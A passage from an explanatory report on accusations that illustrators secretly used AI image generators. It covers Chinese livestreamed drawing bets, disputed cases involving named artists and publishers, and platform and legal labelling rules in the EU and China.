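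Accusers could also win often if many of the verdicts were wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that they win 70 of 100 bets. Perhaps 70 of the artists had used AI and every verdict was correct. Or perhaps only 50 had used AI, and voters ruled against 45 of them and against 25 of the 50 who hadn't. In the second case, more than a third of the losing artists are innocent, but the accusers' record is the same. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to know how the artists made the disputed pictures, and the bets take place because only the artists know that.

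凤凰网 claims that the bets expose more than ten AI users a month. It also reports more than 40 bets in three months, or about 13 or 14 a month, so artists must have lost most of them. This could be because accusers choose their targets well or because accused artists have little chance of winning.

Artists sometimes win these trials. *疯魔化的AI对赌事件* (2026), a critical commentary by the Chinese technology outlet 脑极体, describes the trial of Xiaolin, an artist whose accuser had posted ten pages of supposed evidence. The stake was 4,100 yuan, and the stream ran from 3 p.m. to 9 p.m. Viewers took every pause as a sign that the artist was waiting for a generator. The vote went 59 to 21 in Xiaolin's favour. The details may be unreliable, because the Sina post describes a stream with the same start and end times where the drawing fell far short of the artist's earlier work.

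Researchers could measure the rate of wrong verdicts with mock trials. They would watch artists make a picture by hand, have each artist draw a similar one under the usual trial conditions, and count how often voters decided that the original was AI. Until someone does this, nobody can say how many of the artists who lost real trials had drawn their work by hand.

### Skilled cheats and nervous artists

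Participants thought the test worked best on people who plainly could not draw well enough to have made the disputed picture. One said that ten minutes of sketching could be enough to expose them. The test is much weaker against a skilled artist who used AI to save time, because that artist can draw a similar picture on the livestream. An intermediary recalled a famous case in which an artist could clearly draw the disputed picture and had similar earlier work. Many people still believed that AI had retouched the picture, and the livestream could not settle the question.

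A livestreamed drawing trial is useful as proof only if cheats find it harder than honest artists do, as in Spence's account of signalling. A skilled artist who secretly used a generator would find the trial no harder than an equally skilled artist who didn't.

The stream can also make an honest artist look incompetent. One of the accused artists drew for four hours after a full day at work. Viewers mocked her early on, which hurt her concentration. She called the result "somewhat unsatisfactory", and she lost. It is not clear from her interview whether she had used AI, but a tired person under attack would probably draw worse either way. She also said that the format kept her from standing up, resting and consulting references as she normally would. In another bet, the artist could take toilet breaks of no more than five minutes. Some artists avoided correcting a line in case the correction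 looked suspicious.

Two hours is little time to match a picture that may have taken days, which puts artists who work in short sessions or redraw a face many times at a disadvantage. People who don't know the community's customs are also at a disadvantage. The artist who misunderstood the rules said she had accepted whatever the other side told her.

Artists who withdrew from a trial, perhaps because of stress, fared little better than those who lost, because participants often took withdrawal as indirect confirmation of AI use. When accusers withdrew, people were more likely to treat it as an admission of defeat.

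Artists can cheat the test in other ways. They can hire a stand-in, which participants thought would be hard to detect. In one case, the person negotiating through an artist's account turned out to be speaking for a different artist, who lived near an art academy. Artists can also copy from a reference picture outside the camera's view. 凤凰网 mentions software that lets people trace an image even while streaming.

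### Dishonest intermediaries and abuse

Intermediaries have no legal standing, and the two sides can do little if an intermediary cheats. In one case, an intermediary ran off with the money. Participants also described intermediaries who took bribes, earned a percentage of the stakes or helped the accuser collect evidence. Some intermediaries questioned artists in a hostile tone during the stream.

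Both accusers and artists can face abuse, and it can begin long before the vote. Accusers described attacks during the livestream, and Ziran told 脑极体 that onlookers turn on whoever loses. Some accusers have used the bets to bully artists. The Sina post describes demands for endless changes to the drawing, and pressure on artists to show their faces or reveal private information.

One of the accused artists whom Shen and colleagues interviewed went to the police after people harassed her online, and the police opened an administrative case for insult. Her bet had ended without a verdict, so the vote could not clear her. She said that people announce who won but "few ever speak of the psychological problems". Another participant worried about what public accusations could do in a community with many members under 18.

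An artist who wins a trial receives the accuser's stake, which may be worth a few commissions. But the community has put much more effort into punishing suspected cheats than into restoring the reputations of people it wrongly accused, and some clients may never hear the result.

### Votes on a rule that nobody has agreed

In the survey, members vote on whether the artist used AI, but they disagree about what counts. If an artist generates a picture to find a pose, then draws every line by hand, some voters would call this AI use and others would call it ordinary reference work. The published totals don't show whether the 45 people who voted for the artist in the first documented case believed that no AI was involved or thought that the artist's use of it was acceptable.

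The allegation against Shuixing shows why the definition matters. If Shuixing did copy a generated picture by hand, the result was AI-assisted, since a person made the finished drawing. A client who paid for an original composition would still have good reason to complain, but one who cared mainly about the brushwork might not mind. Drawing a new subject live is a much better test of an artist's brushwork than of where an earlier composition came from.

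Shen and colleagues conclude that members use the bets partly to work out what they mean by AI use, a form of boundary work. But the accused artist bears the burden of this process, and may lose under a definition that voters settled on only after seeing the picture. An agreement listing the forbidden uses in advance would be fairer. Voters could then answer separate questions about references, tracing and generated parts, although a livestream would still give them little evidence about some of these.

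### A filter and a deterrent

Most participants knew about these problems and still thought the practice was worthwhile. One who had been both an accuser and an intermediary did not expect a livestream to give a final answer, and called it "a filter". Others valued the practice for setting rules and making people hesitate before secretly using AI. They also saw few alternatives, because no platform could determine for certain whether a picture involved AI.

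The trials probably catch people who sell pictures far beyond their own ability. Clients who pay for an artist's skill have a strong complaint against such sellers, even if a vote cannot prove how any one picture was made. There is less reason to think the trials deter them. The bets threaten skilled artists least, and a seller whose clients are outside the community may lose few orders after a bad verdict. Someone who loses an account can also start again, and one accused artist said that "if he can open one new account he can open five".

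The bets may also deter honest artists from trying new things, because a sudden change of style can attract suspicion. Participants described artists who keep archives of sketches, project files and recordings in case someone accuses them.

Participants suggested several changes. An established e-commerce platform could hold the stakes so that intermediaries couldn't steal them. Software could replace human intermediaries, and a dedicated site could certify voters. One accuser wanted people to watch the artist draw in person, so that nobody could hide a reference picture off camera. But a skilled artist could draw well in front of witnesses and still have used AI for the disputed picture.

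## Accusations against named artists and publishers

Outside the Chinese commission community, an accusation of AI use rarely leads to anything as organised as a livestreamed trial. A moderator, contest organiser or publisher may decide the matter, but often the argument ends without a decision. Some accused artists have responded with layered files that show a picture developing from a sketch. In other cases the accusers were right, including one where sketches and a layered file had already persuaded a contest's judges that the artist was honest.

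### Artists who answered with files and sketches

In December 2022 the moderators of r/Art, which then had 22 million members, removed the digital painting *A Muse in Warzone* and permanently banned Ben Moran, the artist who posted it. Moran is the lead artist of Kart Studio, a Vietnamese business that paints on commission. The picture was a possible cover for a fantasy novel. Vice's *I Don't Believe You* reports that a colleague began it and Moran finished it in about 100 hours over a month.

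Moran appealed against the ban and offered to send the layered Photoshop file. A moderator replied "I don't believe you", said the design looked so much like AI that it didn't matter whether Moran had painted it, and advised Moran to "find a different style". Moran could not have answered the second objection with a file, because it was about how the picture looked. The forum's rule banned "memes, AI, filters, or other low quality work", which does not obviously cover a hand-painted picture that resembles AI.

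According to PC Gamer's *Artist banned from art subreddit because their work looked AI-generated*, Moran showed sketches and Photoshop files to BuzzFeed News. So many Reddit users protested that the moderators closed the forum to outsiders for several hours, and one protest picture received 125,000 upvotes. But the moderators kept the ban, and one of them told Vice that the protesters seemed to be trolls who had never taken part in the forum, and that giving in would let them "dictate the state of the community". This explanation doesn't address how Moran made the painting, though refusing to give in may be a sensible way to deal with trolls.

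Rui Araizumi, a Japanese illustrator known since the 1990s for the series *Slayers*, came under suspicion after changing style, as the moderator had told Moran to do. In 2023 Araizumi posted the cover of a self-published booklet for Comiket, a comics fair in Tokyo. The drawing and colouring were crisper than in the work that had made Araizumi famous, and many users of X (formerly Twitter) said it was obviously AI. Araizumi replied with screenshots and videos that went through the file layer by layer from the first sketch, showing that even single shadows in the hair had their own layers. Araizumi also explained a hand that people had thought looked wrong, and linked to the ready-made pattern used on the character's clothes. Automaton's *Famous Japanese illustrator accused of using AI generated art* reports that a handful of accusers apologised and most silently deleted their posts.

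Katerina Ladon's evidence was less complete. In June 2024 an official *Dungeons & Dragons* account advertised a new handbook with Ladon's painting of a witch and a cat, and commenters called it AI art. Ladon answered that she painted everything by hand, that the piece was "NOT perfect at all" and that she had finished it under a very tight deadline. She then posted her sketches, and Creative Bloq accepted her account in *This artist shouldn't have to prove that her Dungeons and Dragons art is real*. Sketches alone do not show how an artist painted the final version. But haste is a common cause of odd details, and even the expert artists whom Ha and colleagues tested mistook human slips for signs of AI.

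In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), the Finnish illustrator Johanna Tarkela said she had worked on her craft for decades, only for "some 'detection site'" to label her work machine-generated and for people to spread this as fact. The statement names neither the site nor the picture, so readers cannot check how often that detector is wrong. This matters because detectors differ enormously in how many human works they flag.

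Tarkela asked people to search for an artist's name and look at the portfolio before accusing anyone. This takes a minute and works well for someone who has freelanced full time since 2015, but it would have worked badly for Araizumi, whose older pictures made people doubt the new ones. The bookseller LoveReading4Kids now states in its profile *Johanna Tarkela* that she uses no generative AI.

A quick search would also have prevented a mistake by an art school. The Milan Art Institute posted a guessing game about which pictures AI had made, and gave "AI" as the answer for a waterfall painted by Gwenn Seemel. Commenters wrote that the waterfall was the only picture they had got wrong, but Seemel (2024) explains in *Milan Art Institute's Epic AI Error* that they had guessed correctly. Seemel had images of the painting in progress, but a reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture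 online, leads to the artist's website.

### Accusations that keep coming back

The comic artist David Revoy publishes time-lapse recordings of his work, but commenters still call it AI. Revoy (2026), in *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI*, collected dozens of these comments from Reddit, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook. He thinks the accusations are getting stronger. His collection cannot confirm that, because it leaves out everyone who commented without mentioning AI, but it does show that recordings have not ended the accusations. A recording can convince only the people who watch it, and a popular artist gets new viewers every day who have never seen one.

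Revoy has posted art online for more than 20 years and believes that companies used it heavily to train image generators without his consent. If he is right, his drawings look like AI pictures to the commenters because the models learned from his work.

Accusations can also hurt someone whose client never doubted them. The YouTuber Benn Jordan hired a comic-book illustrator to draw a scene from a recording of a man describing an incident. Jordan added some colour and detail, separated the foreground from the background, and moved a virtual camera through the result. After viewers complained about AI, he published images of the stages. But in *Not Everything is AI Art*, a post from October 2026, he calls the illustrator only "Steve", because people were claiming that Steve used AI and a full credit might harm his reputation. Steve was paid but lost publicity that could have led to more work.

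Jordan says that viewers have made such complaints about every video he has released in the last couple of years, including one teaser that drew them because of its font. He also admits that he unknowingly used a couple of licensed images made with AI in his videos. A viewer who correctly spotted one of those images might naturally, but wrongly, conclude that Steve's drawings were made with AI too.

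Ori Peer, a filmmaker and 3D animator in Montreal, responded to an accusation by inviting other artists to animate notices reading "This film was made without AI". *Humans only!* (It's Nice That, 2026) reports that anyone may use the notices, so they could also appear on films made with a generator.

### Accusations that proved right

The fantasy author Mark Lawrence used to run a cover contest alongside a competition for self-published novels. The entry form asked whether any part of the cover was AI-generated, and Lawrence considered a cover only if the book's author answered "no". The 2023 winner's author had answered "no", but several artists on Twitter identified the cover as AI-generated, according to File 770's *SPFBO Cover Contest Killed*.

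Lawrence (2023) recounts in *AI or not AI?* that he then privately gave the cover's artist several chances to admit using AI, and the artist insisted that he had not. When the artist got home from his day job, he sent sketches, photographs and a Photoshop file with many layers. Lawrence showed them to the judges and to a Facebook group of 2,500 people. Most who responded were convinced, and nobody said they were sure the cover was AI. People on Twitter still did not believe the artist. He withdrew the cover at two in the morning, and Lawrence woke up to what he called "compelling evidence" that it was at least partly AI-generated. Lawrence disqualified it and said there would be no more cover contests, so honest cover artists also lost a prize.

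A commenter on Lawrence's post thought that someone had drawn the sketches afterwards, and pointed out that the file had no layers for the main figure, which was the part people doubted. An anonymous comment is weak evidence about this file, but it suggests a way to judge others like it. Dozens of layers of mist and lettering prove little if the main figure appears all at once. Araizumi's file was much better evidence because it showed the character progressing from a sketch to the finished drawing.

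Contest organisers can also act without publishing their reasons. In June 2024, after complaints about AI pictures among the 300 finalists of its illustration contest, The Pokémon Company International disqualified some entrants and said it would choose replacements. In the statement quoted in Creative Bloq's *Pokémon issues statement on AI-generated entries selected for its illustration contest* (2024), the company said these entrants had broken the rules but did not specify which ones, so other finalists could not learn from it what the organisers had counted as AI use.

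Karen Bachini, a Brazilian influencer, sold illustrations as original work through a subscription service. Customers and artists noticed what they took for signs of AI, and in July 2026 Bachini admitted using AI tools and apologised for misleading buyers. The account in OECD's *Influencer Sells AI-Generated Art as Original, Faces Backlash and Admits Deception*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, is thin because software wrote the summary. It says that Bachini used AI to "create or finalize" the pictures but doesn't specify which, and the difference might well matter to a buyer.

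Wizards of the Coast, which publishes *Dungeons & Dragons* and the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, has had two confirmed cases of AI use in its artwork. In August 2023 it learned that an illustrator had used AI on pictures for a *Dungeons & Dragons* book, and it then barred its artists from using AI (O'Brien, *D&D fans turned off by A.I.-generated art*, 2023). In January 2024, fans saw signs of AI in an advertisement for *Magic*. The company replied, "This art was created by humans and not AI," but later admitted that this was wrong (Techdirt, *WotC Denies Using AI Generative Art In Promo Materials*, 2024).

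The company may have believed its denial. According to Plagiarism Today's *Understanding Wizards of the Coast's New AI Art Debacle* (2024), it most likely responded before it had all the information. A publisher that buys images can know as little about their origin as someone who commissions a portrait online. In that case, its denial is only as reliable as the checks it made.

### Book covers and no-AI clauses

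Tor, a large publisher of science fiction and fantasy, has faced complaints about at least three covers. For Christopher Paolini's *Fractal Noise*, an in-house designer used a picture licensed from a stock library. Locus' *Tor AI Controversy* (2023) reports that Tor said it had not known AI might have made the picture, and kept the cover because of "production constraints". A few months later, Bloomsbury gave a similar explanation for a picture of a wolf on the British paperback of Sarah J. Maas's *House of Earth and Blood*. The stock library had labelled the wolf as AI-generated by the time Locus published *Bloomsbury AI Controversy* (2023), but may not have done so when Bloomsbury licensed it.

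Tor's second case was *Gothikana*, a romance that its Bramble imprint published in January 2024. A book influencer traced parts of the cover to two stock pictures with "Generative AI" in their titles, according to Publishers Weekly's *Tor Books Imprint Bramble Criticized for Use of AI-Generated Art in Gothikana* (2024). If the titles were the same when the designer chose the pictures, the designer could have learned from them that the pictures were AI-generated. An accusation like this is much stronger than one based on an odd-looking hand, because anyone can open the stock library and compare the pictures with the cover.

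The third cover, for *This Crown Will Not Rule Me*, came from an artist Tor had commissioned, so there was no stock picture to look up. AI was used on the cover even though Tor has a no-AI clause in its contracts with artists, and the authors, who write together as Ilona Andrews, have one in their own contract.

Readers raised concerns when Tor revealed the cover, and the authors asked for proof that a person had made it. On 20 November 2026 Tor announced that the art involved generative AI, which neither it nor the authors had known. It apologised, took the design down and promised a new cover. In its statement, Tor did not say how it found out or how much of the picture AI had made. In *Generative AI on This Crown's Cover*, Andrews (2026) thanks two artists whose Instagram comments had alerted the authors, and asks readers not to attack the cover's artist online.

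A no-AI clause explicitly forbids an artist to use AI and gives the client grounds to reject the work. It does not help anyone recognise a breach, so it deters an artist only if someone is likely to discover that they used AI. Tor's art department had received a sketch for this cover, which looked to the authors like any other cover sketch.

Contract clauses also cover only what they specify. Earlier in 2026 the same authors had signed a contract with a video drama company that agreed to use no AI and to employ human actors and writers. They then realised the company's other productions used more generative AI than they were comfortable with, and they are now negotiating to end the contract.

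The authors used to ask artists for sketches and note whether the artists could make revisions. They now plan to request the project files for all the art they commission, even from people they usually work with. They call this insulting to artists but see no alternative. They write that "we have to vet every individual painting".

Artists can fairly easily save layers and drafts if they know before starting that they will have to provide them. If they find out after delivery, they may have already merged the layers. Someone who paints in oils has no digital layers and would need photographs instead. Judging the files is harder. The authors say that they lack expertise in AI, and Lawrence's judges accepted a file that should have worried them. In both cases, artists noticed the problem. A publisher that pays an experienced illustrator to go through each file would probably catch more problems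 than a publisher that only collects the files.

### Denials that outsiders cannot check

In June 2026 the Japanese company Square Enix announced a collection of its *Kingdom Hearts* games, and within hours fans suspected that the cover was AI-generated. Donald Duck had an extra finger on one hand. Fans also found fault with the gears of a clock tower, the mesh of a zip and the tread of a boot, according to Kotaku's *Kingdom Hearts Fans Think They've Unraveled the Bizarre Mystery*. An artist who had studied the work of the series' designer, Tetsuya Nomura, was sure that Nomura had drawn the picture, and suggested that someone had later used AI to separate the characters for other versions of the box. Another fan suspected that someone had used an AI tool to increase the picture's resolution.

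Square Enix said its development team had made the Kingdom Hearts Collection artwork "without the use of generative AI" and attributed the faults to human error. Video Games Chronicle's *Square Enix denies claims its Kingdom Hearts Collection artwork was AI-generated* notes that later versions corrected Donald's hand. By August the company had issued three revised versions, but people were still suspicious, according to Creative Bloq's *The Square Enix AI fiasco convinces me we all need to start*. A writer for Nintendo Wire also remained unconvinced by the denial.

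The dispute is unresolved. The corrections do not help settle it, because the company would want to fix an extra finger whether a person or a program had drawn it. A denial is only slightly more useful. Suppose a fan thinks there is a 50% chance that a cover involved AI, and that companies always deny a false accusation and deny a true one 80% of the time. A denial should then lower the fan's estimate only to 44%. A layered file showing Donald's hand at each stage could change that estimate much more.

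Individual artists may not be free to publish such a file. In 2025 a visitor to the convention Anime NYC posted an accusation that James C. Mulligan, who has illustrated three cards for the game *Disney Lorcana*, had used AI for backgrounds and lied about it. The post had more than 2.7 million views, according to Gretchen in *Disney Lorcana Artist Responds to Viral Accusations of AI Generated Artwork*. Mulligan denies using AI and denies a claim that he had been blacklisted from *Lorcana*.

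*Disney Lorcana Artist James C. Mulligan Denies AI Use*, a page on the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that Mulligan was waiting for permission from Ravensburger, the game's publisher, to release his layered files, and that he had received threats against himself and his family. Neither Ravensburger nor Disney had confirmed any blacklisting. Nobody has shown publicly how he made the disputed backgrounds. An artist under contract may need a client's consent to show unfinished work, so a delay in releasing the files is poor evidence of guilt.

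### Who has to prove it

In nearly all of these disputes, the accuser only had to point out something odd, and the artist then had to produce working files. Tom May, who wrote Creative Bloq's column on Square Enix, advises artists to keep drafts and record their screens. This is sensible, but Automaton points out that some artists keep no such records or do not work in layers.

People who post "obviously AI" on X normally stake nothing on the claim, unlike accusers in the Chinese livestream trials, who usually stake money. Araizumi kept a record of the most malicious posts after someone suggested filing defamation charges, but a lawsuit would be a large undertaking for an illustrator who wants to get back to work.

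Publishers and contest organisers have good reason to ask artists for their files. A publisher has paid for the picture and will have to answer for it, and a contest organiser has rules to enforce. Both can also state the requirement in advance and look at the files in private. A stranger online does not have the same claim on an artist's time. Anyone who asks for proof should be willing to look at it, but the r/Art moderator was unwilling to do so.

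### How far corrections travel

Moran's defence probably reached more people than the original suspicion did, because the moderators had acted against a single post and the public learned about it from Moran's own complaint. One YouTube video about the ban had nearly 365,000 views within days. Moran had an unusually good story, with a named decision-maker and a rude reply to quote, but the publicity did not get the ban lifted.

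Araizumi's accusers mostly deleted their posts, and Ladon was replying to a post that has since disappeared. Deleting an accusation stops it from spreading further but doesn't correct it for people who have already read it. In a hypothetical case, 100,000 people see a false accusation and 30,000 believe it. If the artist's reply reaches half of the believers and convinces 80% of those, 18,000 people still think the artist used AI. Corrections from the accusers themselves would reduce that number most, because their followers saw the original claim.

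None of the reports on these cases compares how many people saw the accusation with how many saw the reply. The post about Mulligan, for instance, had 2.7 million views, but the reports give no figure for his denial.

### How a confirmed case affects the next one

The accusations against Ladon came ten months after the illustrator's AI use at *Dungeons & Dragons* became public, and five months after the false denial about *Magic*. Creative Bloq wrote in its article on Ladon that it was natural for fans to be suspicious after such controversies.

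A scandal can change how a viewer judges the same picture. A viewer who does as well as the professional artists tested by Ha and colleagues would correctly flag 75% of AI pictures and wrongly flag 24% of human ones. If this viewer believes that 2% of a publisher's pictures involve AI, that belief implies a 6% chance that a picture they flag is AI. If a scandal raises their estimate to 20%, the chance for the same picture rises to 44%.

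One confirmed case is a weak reason for such a large change, since it concerns one picture among the hundreds or thousands that a publisher uses. The publisher may also have become stricter, as Wizards of the Coast did in 2023. The company's false denial in January 2024 was a better reason for doubt, because it showed that the company could not vouch for its own pictures. But Ladon had no part in that and, like an honest seller in Akerlof's market, was judged by what others had done.

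Confirmed cases also reward accusers. Readers of *This Crown Will Not Rule Me* were told "You were right" and that nobody would have caught the problem without them. The thanks were deserved, but they may also encourage people who are worse at spotting AI images to speak up about the next cover. An artist whom those people wrongly accuse will find it harder to persuade anyone that the accusation is mistaken.

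### What news reports leave out

Journalists choose cases with a famous name, a comic detail or a dramatic reversal, so their stories cannot show how often accusations are true. Their impressions also conflict. Automaton's article on Araizumi described "AI witch hunts" against artists as almost an everyday occurrence. Creative Bloq treated the false accusation against Ladon as a rare exception, although Moran and Araizumi had also been falsely accused.

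Selective reporting can also make serious harm from false accusations look more common than it is. Suppose 1,000 artists face false accusations in a year, and ten of them lose a job or a place in a forum because of them. If news sites report half of those ten cases and one in 200 of the others, readers will see about ten stories. Half of those stories will involve a serious loss, although only 1% of the accused artists suffered one.

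Counting public accusations can also understate how often artists are suspected. Illustrators in surveys fear art directors who blacklist on suspicion of AI use, but these art directors do not announce it. An illustrator who stops getting calls may never learn of the suspicion, and so would have no accusation to answer or report to the press.

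## Rules that require AI pictures to be labelled or ban them

Many art sites now have rules about AI, and the European Union and China have passed labelling laws. Written rules could replace some private suspicion, since an artist can more easily show that they followed a rule than disprove a rumour. But most sites rely on the person posting a picture to say whether a generator made it, and the European law does not require a visible label on most AI illustrations. An unlabelled picture may therefore be AI-generated even if nobody has broken a rule.

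### ArtStation's rules since 2022

In December 2022, thousands of artists posted the same protest image on ArtStation, a portfolio site they use to find paying work. AI-generated pictures had recently filled parts of its homepage. According to 80 Level's *ArtStation's Artists Have United in Protest Against AI-Generated Images*, the artists demanded that the site remove AI content. GamesRadar+'s *ArtStation protests intensify after Epic says it won't ban AI images* reports that Epic Games, which then owned ArtStation, refused to ban AI images. It names the illustrator Nicholas Kole and the costume designer Imogen Chayes as leading figures in the protest.

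ArtStation promised new terms and tags the next day, according to 80 Level's *ArtStation Responds to the "No to AI-Generated Images" Protest*. It then introduced a "NoAI" tag that artists could add to their projects. The new terms prohibited companies from training image generators on tagged work, according to ArtStation's *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022).

ArtStation's opt-out tag addressed the complaint about consent by specifying what AI companies could do with a picture. It did not address the complaint about deception, because it did not show viewers how the artist had made the picture. PC Gamer's *ArtStation will allow artists to opt out of AI programs* noted that some protesters still objected to seeing AI images beside handmade art, with only an honour system to separate them.

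The protesters wanted different rules. In *Support Human Artists*, the artist nattosoup asked for compulsory tags and categories as an absolute minimum. In *Taking My Stance*, another artist, podcreature, accepted AI as a step in the process but did not want pictures made from text prompts on a site for professionals. Podcreature had used AI to project a hand-drawn texture onto the sign in the protest picture, so a ban on every use of AI would have removed that picture too.

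ArtStation went further in September 2026, shortly after KitBash bought it from Epic. The NoAI tag now applies to every new and existing project unless the artist turns it off, and the site is working with the internet company Cloudflare to block programs that collect pictures in bulk. 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* reports that the site admitted its "CreatedWithAI" label and filters had not done enough to stop generated pictures from crowding out other work. ArtStation promised better tools but did not say what they would be or when they would arrive.

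ArtStation still allows AI pictures. It requires the CreatedWithAI label only on products sold in its marketplace, so a portfolio can include generated pictures without it. Generated pictures also carry the NoAI tag, which is now the default, so an art director would be wrong to take the tag to mean that the artist used no AI.

*ArtStation is taking action against AI art* (Foley, 2026) reports that some artists think it would be easier for the site to simply ban AI art. A ban would at least make the site's position clear, but enforcing it would be harder, since even the expert artists tested by Ha and colleagues wrongly flagged about a fifth of human pictures as AI.

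### Tags that makers attach themselves

Pixiv's compulsory AI tag makes its rule stricter than ArtStation's. Like DeviantArt, though, it relies mainly on makers to tag their own work.

How a site treats tagged pictures affects how many people tag honestly. On Pixiv, people who admitted using AI still had an audience in the period Wei and Tyson studied. Cubebrush, an online shop for digital art resources, gives them almost no audience. Since May 2025, it has required sellers to tag AI-made products, which it then automatically hides from other users (Thacker, 2025). If sellers leave the tag off, Cubebrush deletes the product, according to 80 Level's *Cubebrush Marketplace Prohibits AI-Generated Content*.

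A Cubebrush seller who tags a product honestly therefore loses about as much as one who is caught leaving the tag off. The seller who leaves it off can also keep selling until somebody notices. Closing a whole shop over one untagged product would deter sellers much more, but it would also do much more harm to a seller whom the site wrongly accused.

### Meta's label on edited photographs

In 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began to label pictures "Made with AI". Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only edited. That July, Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

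Platforms can identify AI pictures automatically by reading the data that software saves in a file. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) explains that several platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn, have adopted a standard called C2PA, which can record the AI tool used, the author and the editing history. Such a record can correctly state that a photographer used an AI tool without showing that the tool changed anything a viewer would care about. A "Made with AI" label based on that record describes the whole picture, even if AI was used only for a minor edit.

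"AI info" is less likely to be false, because it doesn't mean that AI made the picture, but it is also less informative. Someone who sees it above an illustration can't tell whether the artist used AI to remove a speck of dust or generated the picture from a prompt, and may assume the worse of the two.

### Bans at conventions and galleries

San Diego Comic-Con used to let people display AI work in its art show but not sell it. By January 2026 it had banned such work completely, after artists objected. 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback* quotes one critic's account of a reply from the show's organiser, Glen Wooten. According to this account, the ban on sales dated from when AI was just starting to spread and was meant to discourage people from entering AI works. Wooten seemed to oppose generative AI too, but could not change the policy until artists complained loudly.

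Some conventions enforce their bans in person. At Dragon Con in September 2025, the organisers called the police to escort a vendor out for selling AI art. Removing someone from a building is easier than keeping them off a website, where they can quickly open a new account. Organisers can also question the vendor and look at the rest of the stock before deciding. But they still have to judge whether a generator made the pictures, and mistakenly expelling someone in front of customers and colleagues could be very damaging.

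Other venues have chosen to show AI art. May (2026) reports in *Everyone in this AI art row has a point* that a Belfast gallery's decision to do so split creative workers in August 2026. An artist who uses a generator may be welcome at one venue and banned from the next, so they have to read each venue's rules.

### What the European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop image generators and put them on the market ("providers") to give the output a mark that software can read. People and organisations that use AI professionally ("deployers") must tell viewers when a picture is a deepfake. The law defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely seem authentic or truthful.

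A hobbyist who posts generated pictures for fun has no duty under the Act. Freelancers and anyone who regularly earns money from such pictures do have duties, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. If a freelancer operates the AI on behalf of a company and under its control, the company remains responsible as the deployer.

The duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law came into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports, but it didn't change that date. Only providers of systems already on the market had extra time, until 2 December 2026, to add the machine-readable marks. Nobody has to label pictures made before August, though the Commission encourages it. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach 15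 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, though authorities can take the size of a small business into account.

Artists have a lighter duty if the deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. They still have to disclose it, but in a way that does not spoil the display or enjoyment of the work. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to complying with the law, lets a gallery put the notice at the entrance, in a leaflet or on the ticket. A website can put the label beside the picture instead of on it, as long as viewers don't have to click to find it.

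By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the image-generator company Black Forest Labs, according to the European Commission (2026). Midjourney and Stability AI were not on the list. They must still comply with Article 50 when they offer their generators in the EU, but have to show their compliance in another way.

### AI illustrations that need no visible label

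In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2026) breaks the definition of a deepfake into four tests. The picture must closely resemble its subject. The subject must be a person, object, place, entity or event, and it must exist or plausibly could exist. The picture must also falsely appear authentic or truthful to the people likely to see it.

Much of what illustrators draw fails at least one of these tests. The guidelines do not count pictures of dragons, humans flying unaided or elephants driving cars as deepfakes, provided the picture has no potential to mislead. They also exclude an AI-generated cartoon of an existing image of a historical event, and the invented forests and castles in video games. An anime portrait of a client's character probably isn't a deepfake either, even if the character is an ordinary woman in a café, because few viewers would take the drawing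 for a record of a real event.

The table shows how the guidelines apply to several kinds of picture. The cases are examples, and a regulator would consider the context of each one.

| Picture | Visible label in the EU? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generated portrait of a dragon, sold by a freelancer | No | The subject could not exist, and nobody is likely to be misled |
| Generated anime portrait of an invented woman, sold by a freelancer | Probably not | Viewers would not take it for a real scene |
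| Realistic generated picture of a politician in an obvious satire | Yes, with the lighter duty | It is a deepfake in an evidently satirical work |
| Realistic generated picture of a flooded street on a news site | Yes, with the full duty | The flood could have happened, and readers expect news pictures to be true |
| The same flood picture, posted by a hobbyist | No | Private use is outside the law |
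| Hand-drawn portrait sharpened with AI | No | The edit does not change what the picture means |

Article 50 mainly addresses whether a picture misleads people about the world. A client who commissions a picture of a dragon knows that dragons don't exist, but wants to know who painted it. The law mostly leaves that question to the client and the artist.

Some of the Commission's wording could support a broader reading. It counts artworks as "objects", and it says authenticity includes whether content is what it purports to be in its "source or creation process". A generated picture that a seller presents as a photograph of a real oil painting could therefore meet all four tests. The guidelines also list AI-generated music that resembles an existing artist's individual style as a deepfake with the lighter duty. A generated picture in a living illustrator's style might be treated the same way,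 but the Commission gives no example of such a picture.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* points out that other laws, including consumer protection law, continue to apply alongside Article 50. A business that sold an AI-generated picture of a dragon as hand-painted might break those laws even though Article 50 required no label.

The generator's provider still has to put a machine-readable mark on the dragon. Such marks cover far more illustrations than visible labels do. *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) describes a March 2026 proposal by the code's drafters to combine secured data in the file with a watermark in the picture. A screenshot removes the file data but may not remove the watermark. Viewers won't see either one unless a platform or detection tool reads it for them.

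Providers don't have to mark minor edits. The Commission's examples include noise removal, sharpening, small colour corrections and colourising black-and-white images. If the last example covers line art, an illustrator could have AI colour a whole drawing without the tool marking it. A client who paid for hand colouring probably wouldn't consider that a minor edit. But the Commission also says the exception doesn't cover edits that change the content's meaning, style or intent, so automatic colouring of an illustration could still need a mark.

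### China's broader rules

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, apply to more than deepfakes. They require both visible labels and hidden ones in the file, and people who post AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms must check for the hidden labels. If a platform finds no hidden label or declaration but detects other traces of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe the measures as part of a wider campaign against harmful online content.

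The Chinese measures help clients more than the European law does, because they cover generated pictures of imaginary things, such as dragons. But they also lead platforms to publicly label pictures they only suspect are generated, so a detector's mistake can appear next to an illustrator's work with the site's authority. In Europe, illustrators have no duty to label work that merely looks generated, and Article 50 does not require platforms to label it for them.

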